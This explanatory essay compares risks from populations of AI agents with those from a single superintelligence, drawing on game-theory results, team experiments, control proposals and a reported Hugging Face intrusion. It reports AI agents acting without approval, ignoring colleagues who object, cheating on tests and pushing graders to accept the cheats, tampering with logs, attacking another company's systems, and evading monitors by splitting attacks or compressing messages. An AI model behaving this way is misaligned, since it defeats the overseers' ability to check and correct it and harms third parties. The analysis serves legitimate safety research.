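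Britain has no special law on liability for AI agents either. Its Consumer Protection Act 1987 imposes strict liability for defective products, but it is doubtful whether software supplied by itself counts as a product. The Law Commission, which recommends legal reforms for England and Wales, began reviewing the Act in 2025. Courts there can order a company to reveal who used its services to commit a wrong. When several people are liable for the same damage, judges divide the cost as they find just and equitable, so they could take fault into account, which Shapley division would not.

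British law already has a simpler system for self-driving cars. Under the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, the insurer pays the victim first and can then recover the money from whoever was at fault, such as the manufacturer. The victim does not have to work out whether the driver, the software or a faulty part caused the crash. Extending this to agents would require compulsory insurance and a way to identify each agent, as number plates identify cars.

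## Whether a population is a different risk from a single superintelligence

Insurance and the courts can deal with a crashed server or a damaged reputation, but they would be of little use after a catastrophe. If making every agent safe were enough to make a population safe, current work on single systems could prevent a catastrophe from either a population or a superintelligence.

### Agents that wait for approval only when alone

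An agent is corrigible if it lets people correct it or switch it off. In *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game*, Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond (2026) asked whether a group of corrigible agents is also corrigible. They started from a 2017 model by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, in which an agent is unsure whether an action would do good or harm. The agent can take the action, switch itself off, or wait for a person to approve or veto the action. If it waits, the person will probably veto a harmful action, but can make mistakes.

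Let the agent's estimate of the action's value follow a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and let β measure how erratically the person decides. The agent waits when

|μ| ≤ σ²/(2β).

An agent that is too sure of its estimate, or that expects the person to judge badly, does not wait.

To illustrate the problem for groups, Agrawal and colleagues use the example of two countries whose AI systems have both detected a threat to undersea cables. The first number in each cell below is the first system's payoff.

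| | Second acts | Second waits | Second switches off |
|---|---|---|---|
| First acts | 3, 3 | 4, 2 | 4, 0 |
| First waits | 2, 4 | 6, 6 | 5, 0 |
| First switches off | 0, 4 | 0, 5 | 0, 0 |

If the second system is off, the first gets 5 by waiting for approval and 4 by acting without it, so it would appear corrigible if tested alone. If the second system acts, the first gets 3 by acting and only 2 by waiting. Both systems may therefore act without approval, even though both would do better if both waited.

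But it is also stable for both systems to wait. With these payoffs, a system does at least as well by waiting as by acting if it assigns at least a one in three chance to the other waiting. The two governments could avoid the bad outcome by giving each system good evidence that the other will wait.

For its main model, which is more general, the paper proves that corrigible agents stay corrigible in a group of any size if the value of their actions together is the sum of the separate values. The guarantee fails without that condition. For example, with σ = 1 and β = 1, an agent whose μ is 0.4 waits, because the limit is 0.5. But if two actions are worth an extra 0.15 when taken together, and the agent expects the other agent to act, its own action is worth 0.55 on average and it goes ahead without asking.

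An agent with a μ of 0.1 would keep waiting until the extra value exceeded 0.4, so a weak interaction affects only agents that were already close to the limit. But agents that compete for servers or build on one another's work may interact strongly. Agrawal and colleagues analysed such interactions only for pairs of agents, leaving open whether larger groups would do worse or coordinate more easily.

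### Teams that behave worse than one agent

Experiments with language models show a similar failure in teams whose members all work for the same operator. Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, gave 12 tasks to single agents and to teams running on the same model. In ten of the tasks, an AI consultancy had to write a business plan. The researchers based these ten tasks on cases in which American federal agencies had punished companies. In one task, the client wanted to raise a regional bank's profits. In the real case, the lender Countrywide Financial had raised its profits through discriminatory lending and later paid a $335 million settlement.

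The other two tasks were to write software. One program recommended news articles from a collection in which false stories tended to attract more views. The other decided which hospital patients to treat for sepsis. Treating a patient cost eight times as much as discharging one.

Teams running on Claude Opus 4.1 served the business goals better than single agents did but behaved worse. A grader scored the consultancy's plans from 1 to 7 against principles adapted from Claude's constitution, which sets out how Anthropic wants its models to behave. Single agents scored 2.92 points higher than teams. They also refused more often, and refusals earned top marks, but the gap was still 2.27 points without refusals. People who rated 74 of the plans without knowing which kind of system wrote them also preferred the single agents' plans, scoring them 0.72 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.38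 for the teams' plans.

The transcripts suggest two causes. When a manager divided up the work, agents with narrow jobs, such as financial projections, did not consider who might get hurt. Agents with broader roles sometimes objected, but the others ignored their emails and then stopped writing to them. Reviewers did not help much either; one approved a colleague's plan for promoting misinformation even though it had written a more balanced program itself.

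With a newer model, Opus 4.5, the teams' disadvantage nearly disappeared in two of the three settings. On a scale from 0 to 1, it fell from 0.48 to 0.05 in the consultancy and from 0.15 to 0.01 on the sepsis task. It stayed at 0.14 on the news task, where teams and single agents improved by the same amount. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and GPT-5-mini showed no consistent gap, though GPT-4.1 scored badly even alone.

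These results show that good behaviour sometimes fails to carry over from one agent to a team, but not that it usually fails to. The consultancies had at most 16 members, and an operator can test a whole team before using it. Repeating the experiment with current models and teams of several hundred would help show whether the gap stays closed as teams grow. If it does, making individual agents safe would seem to be most of what is needed. If it reopens, population risk would need its own safeguards.

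Anderson cites work by Makins and colleagues showing that monitors reading each agent's record separately miss attacks split among several agents. A monitor that reads all the records together might catch these attacks, but only if one organisation holds all the records.

### Processes that continue whoever takes part

AI researcher Andrew Critch thinks that looking at agents one by one can miss the cause of a catastrophe. His 2021 essay *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* describes processes that tend to reach the same result whichever agents carry out the steps. His example is a group walking to a restaurant. If one person wanders off, the rest keep going and that person catches up. The group still arrives even if different people lead at different times.

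Critch's main story is about a "production web". Companies adopt software that helps managers make decisions, and those that automate most of their management outcompete the rest. Automated mining, construction and manufacturing companies begin trading mainly with one another, in digital currencies that regulators cannot follow. People receive so many cheap goods that it is hard to argue in court that the companies do harm. By the time everyone agrees that the companies' aims are incompatible with human survival, people depend on the companies too much to stop them. The companies eventually use up or destroy the farmland, drinking water and oxygen that people need.

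In a second version, engineering becomes automated before management. In a third, banks automate too and governments demand better reports, but countries with looser rules attract the companies, and the stricter countries loosen theirs. The ending is the same each time because the companies face the same competitive pressure. Critch concludes that giving every agent a strong preference for human survival would help, but that people should also reduce that pressure.

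The story doesn't fully separate the process from the agents. Critch stipulates that training gave the companies' software opaque objectives, and that board members cannot tell whether the companies serve people or merely appease them. If the software had honestly reported where things were heading, the boards would have had time to object. Critch could answer that a board that objected would lose business to its rivals, as the strict governments did. That is a good reason to expect companies to automate faster than they would like, but a weaker reason to expect extinction, since honest software would warn the rivals too. The companies' systems are also far beyond modest ability, since the companies can run mines and design their own successors.

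His shorter story of a "flash war" could happen with less capable AI. Two countries each build a system to detect attacks, and each country promises massive retaliation. One system malfunctions, and the resulting war kills everyone. It makes little difference whether the system launches the weapons or misinforms the people who do. More reliable detectors would reduce the danger, and so would an agreement that removed the threat of instant retaliation.

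Researchers could check Critch's account against ordinary markets by looking at what happens when a large company holds back from automating some decision. He would predict that its competitors keep automating and take its customers, perhaps within months. If the competitors slow down too, the choices of particular companies matter more than he suggests.

### Sudden collapse and slow damage

In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024), the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh instead contrasts two ways AI could cause an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a decline from which humanity never recovers. In the usual picture, which she calls "decisive", a superintelligence causes the catastrophe in one abrupt event. On her "accumulative" hypothesis, many smaller disruptions weaken society until a shock it would once have survived brings it down.

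Her illustration is set in 2040. Faked evidence has made public debate nearly impossible, criminals use household devices to attack power grids, and governments watch everyone. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. Each problem makes the others harder to fix. Surveillance, for instance, provokes resistance, which governments answer with more surveillance.

The obvious objection is that societies usually recover from such disruptions, as share prices did after the 2010 flash crash. But recovery prevents collapse only if it keeps the total damage below the level at which society collapses. If disruptions add d units of damage a year and society repairs a fraction r of the existing damage each year, the total levels off at d/r. With two new units a year and a repair rate of 10%, damage starting from zero approaches 20 units. If society collapses at 15 units,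 damage reaches that level in the fourteenth year. With a repair rate of 20%, damage never exceeds 10 units, so society does not collapse.

Recoverable harms can add up to an unrecoverable one, but only if they arrive faster than people repair them. The feedback loops Kasirzadeh describes could slow those repairs. A country with no trusted newspapers, for example, may take longer to notice and correct a fraud. Her hypothesis would gain support if recovery from similar incidents took longer each year, and lose support if recovery times held steady or fell.

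Her distinction also differs from the one between many agents and one. A single company's surveillance system could do slow damage, and a large population could cause a sudden disaster. Anderson warns that agents sharing an environment, such as a laboratory's main code repository, might all become harmful after reading the same text. None of them would need a lasting harmful goal beforehand, so this could surprise even a developer that had tested for such goals.

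### General ability in a network, and rules to contain it

Tomašev and colleagues describe a patchwork AGI, in which a population of limited agents together acquires the general ability that people fear in a single system, making the two risks less distinct. They expect economic pressure towards this outcome because the strongest model is too expensive for most jobs, so businesses buy cheaper specialised agents and need a way to combine them. General ability might build up gradually, or arrive suddenly when someone introduces a better program for dividing work among agents.

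Testing agents one at a time would not reveal patchwork AGI, in which a group has general abilities that none of its members has alone. Tomašev and colleagues suggest tracking the hardest tasks that groups can solve and their members cannot, and how many fields those tasks cover. They would also look for stable clusters of agents that exchange unusually large amounts of data. A group that included people would count as a weaker form of patchwork AGI if the agents set the goals and hired people only for narrow jobs.

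Their proposed defence has four layers: market rules, minimum safety standards for each agent, monitoring, and regulation. The market would be partly sealed off, with people checking important outputs before they took effect outside. The rules include:

- **Deposits.** An agent puts up money before a risky job and forfeits it if an independent AI overseer finds malice or negligence.
- **Charges for harm to others.** An agent that fills a shared database with text that is 95% redundant pays a high fee, because it makes searching harder for everyone.
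- **Automatic limits.** The market slows or isolates agents if, for example, they begin creating new agents unusually fast.
- **Safety certificates.** Certified agents can charge more, which offsets the cost of safety checks that might otherwise put them at a disadvantage.

Deposits would have to be large if the overseer missed most offences. If an agent gains $100 by cheating and the overseer catches one cheat in five, the deposit must exceed $500 for cheating to lose money on average. That could exclude small operators from risky but useful work.

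Tomašev and colleagues suggest that a population might be easier to govern than a single AGI, because regulators can watch and restrict transactions between agents more easily than they can correct the inner workings of a model. This seems right for a market with an owner who can enforce the rules. It is less convincing for the open internet, where OpenAI's agents turned an old wiki into a message board. The proposal also relies on people to check outputs, and Tomašev and colleagues concede that a highly capable system might overwhelm or manipulate these checkers.

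They also acknowledge that the layers work well only if their failures are largely unrelated. Four independent layers that each miss 10% of attacks would together miss one in 10,000. But if one attack in 100 exploits a weakness common to all four, the layers would together miss at least one in 100. AI overseers built on the same model as the agents they judge could easily share such a weakness.

Patchwork AGI would become more plausible if groups of cheap agents began, in many fields, to solve problems that no single model could. So far, using a better model has sometimes helped far more than adding agents. On the hacking benchmark discussed earlier, it would take an estimated 180 copies of one OpenAI model to match a single copy of its successor.

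### When many copies amount to one agent

A group of cooperating copies might also amount to a single powerful agent. The AI researcher Richard Ngo considers this possibility in his 2020 essay *AGIs as collectives*. He writes that the problem for chimpanzees was that millions of humans built up a shared culture that made them far more capable together, not that any one human could take over the world. Developers will likewise want to run many copies of an AGI and let them share what they learn.

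Ngo compares a collective of AI agents with a single AGI that can do the same amount of intellectual work. The collective might be easier to understand, because its members have to communicate through messages that people could read. It would probably be less single-minded, since its members might want different things. But it could reorganise itself more easily than a single system could rearrange its parts, and competition among members might push the whole group towards dangerous behaviour. It could also be harder to retrain, because a developer would struggle to tell which members contributed to a result. Ngo does not conclude which would be safer overall.

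One commenter on the essay doubts that there is a sharp boundary between one AI and many. The commenter argues that if every cable between two groups of computers were cut and both groups kept pursuing goals, it would make sense to count at least two agents. The commenter also questions the hope that messages would be readable, because limiting how much members of a population can send would encourage them to compress their messages until they looked like random noise.

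Ngo's argument applies only partly to modest agents, because he assumes that each member of the population is generally intelligent. Even among capable agents, sharing a model does not guarantee a shared purpose. When three copies of one Claude model received incompatible instructions, they sabotaged one another for hours.

The Hugging Face intrusion suggests the opposite. Ajeya Cotra, one of the outside investigators, writes in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* that she had expected to find a single initial agent or a test designed for several agents. Instead, about 1,200 separate agents had formed large teams. According to Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026), they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files and developed a hierarchy. The agent that created the message board passed its work to a successor when its computing budget ran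 low, and the successor assigned jobs to the others.

OpenAI was running tens of thousands of agents, so most did not join, though many may never have found the board. Those that joined faced similar tests and had similar reasons to cheat, while the copies in the programming dispute had different orders and fought each other. Whether agents act together therefore seems to depend at least as much on their situation as on their shared model.

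A better test would give copies of a model to users with opposing interests, such as a buyer and a seller, and let the copies talk privately. It would be reasonable to treat the copies as one agent if they regularly sacrificed their users' interests for a common aim, and as separate agents that think alike if each kept serving its own user.

### Do swarms become more ambitious?

Anderson argues that groups of agents acting without permission, which he calls rogue swarms, will tend to have more ambitious goals than the agents they form from. His three reasons loosely follow a post by Hu and Mallen.

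The first concerns how swarms form. An agent with an ambitious goal is more likely to get stuck working alone and look for help. If 100 agents in a population of 10,000 had ambitious goals, and half of them sought help while only 5% of the rest did, their network would begin with 50 ambitious agents and 495 others. Ambitious agents would make up about 9% of the network, compared with 1% of the population, but they would still be a small minority.

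That minority could shape the whole network only if its goals spread. Anderson's second reason is that they might, because agents that want more influence will try harder to persuade others. His third is that selection will favor swarms with persistent goals if operators or accidents keep breaking swarms up, and he expects persistent goals to be more ambitious too.

The evidence from the Hugging Face intrusion is mixed. Agents mostly sought one another out after getting stuck, as the first argument would lead us to expect, but the test they were stuck on was very hard. Anderson acknowledges that the swarm stayed focused on the modest goal of getting the answers. OpenAI cleared the original message board without noticing what it was, and the agents later set it up again. That might show persistence, but similar agents facing the same test could also have had the same idea twice.

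Greenblatt (2026), who took part in the investigation, reports that agents found a way to cheat on every task within four hours. They then spent days trying to make the scoring system accept their cheats, and tried to tamper with logs. The blog Lawyers, Guns & Money adds that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn about the automated grader, since they already had the answers. The agents were still trying to pass a test, but their methods had become much more ambitious, and the methods mattered more to Hugging Face than the goal.

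Jack Clark's newsletter Import AI (2026) raises a related worry that channels agents create for themselves could make it easier for them to develop harmful goals. Researchers could test both claims in a sealed network by giving some agents a large goal and others a small one, and having them all try to recruit others equally often. If more agents still adopted the large goal, Anderson's argument for drift would be much stronger. If both goals spread equally well, whether a swarm became ambitious would depend mainly on who started it.

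### A superintelligence, defenders and existing institutions

Some people may accept these dangers but think a superintelligence would make them irrelevant, since a system that could outplan humanity could presumably also outplan a crowd of modestly capable agents. *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* (2026) answers that even a single AGI would have to deal with lesser agents, institutions and people, so the world would still need rules for an economy of many agents. Those rules, however, would do little to protect people from a system able to evade them.

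Timing is a better reason to treat populations as a separate risk. Large populations of agents already exist, and they could do serious damage before any superintelligence appears. They could also weaken the institutions that would have to control a superintelligence, or give it agents to do its work. The case against treating populations separately would be strongest if one developer's best system became far more capable than all others. If cheap models kept catching up within months, populations would remain important for longer.

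Defenders can use agents as well. Import AI suggests that people may need to release friendly agents onto the internet to act like white blood cells. It discusses research on an AI-driven computer worm whose copies retry difficult targets, each with a new line of reasoning. If each attempt had an independent 5% chance of success, 50 attempts would break into 92% of targets. One repair can make every later attempt at the same flaw fail, so a defender does not need 50 agents to match them, but it is hard to get the repair to every vulnerable machine in time. Defensive agents that spread by themselves might do this quickly, but, like the cane toads, they could become pests. Defenders would have the advantage if they could repair most machines before a worm reached them.

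It is also somewhat reassuring that human societies already manage millions of selfish and fallible people through laws, markets and professional standards. But these institutions rely on people being different from one another, slow to multiply and afraid of punishment. Anthropic adds that they are designed for oversight at human speed, while interactions among agents may come to outnumber those involving people. Some institutions have already adapted to fast machines. During the flash crash, for example, an exchange automatically paused trading. As agents take over more of an activity such as lending or online trade, losses from error and fraud would show whether other institutions can adapt too. Steady losses would support the optimists, but if losses grew faster than the activity, that would suggest existing controls depended on having people in the market.

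### The two pictures side by side

Aligning an agent means giving it goals that match what people want from it. The table compares what alignment would achieve for a population of agents and for a single superintelligence, along with the other main differences between the two.

| | Population of modest agents | Single superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| Warning signs | More frequent failures, slower recoveries, or groups that solve tasks no member can | Dangerous abilities or deception in tests, unless the system hides them |
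| Speed | Minutes for a shared failure, years for accumulated damage | Perhaps very sudden, once the system no longer needs people |
| Who can intervene | Operators, model providers, cloud hosts, exchanges and courts, but none controls the whole population | Mainly the developer, before the system can resist |
| Worst plausible harm | Widespread fraud and outages, or the collapse of institutions if damage outpaces repair | Extinction, or permanent loss of human control |
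| What aligning each agent achieves | Prevents many failures, but not all those caused by interaction or competition | Most of what is needed, if the alignment lasts as the system becomes more capable |

The row on worst harms is the most speculative. No incident has come close to either outcome, and the case for institutional collapse rests on scenarios like Kasirzadeh's rather than measurements. The last row has better support, though most of the evidence comes from small groups and older models.

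A population can also move from the left column towards the right. OpenAI launched its agents as separate workers on separate tests, and within days many of them had leaders, a division of labour and a common target. A developer therefore cannot choose safeguards based only on how the agents were set up. It also has to watch for new connections between them, and be able to cut those connections before it knows whether it is dealing with one agent or many.
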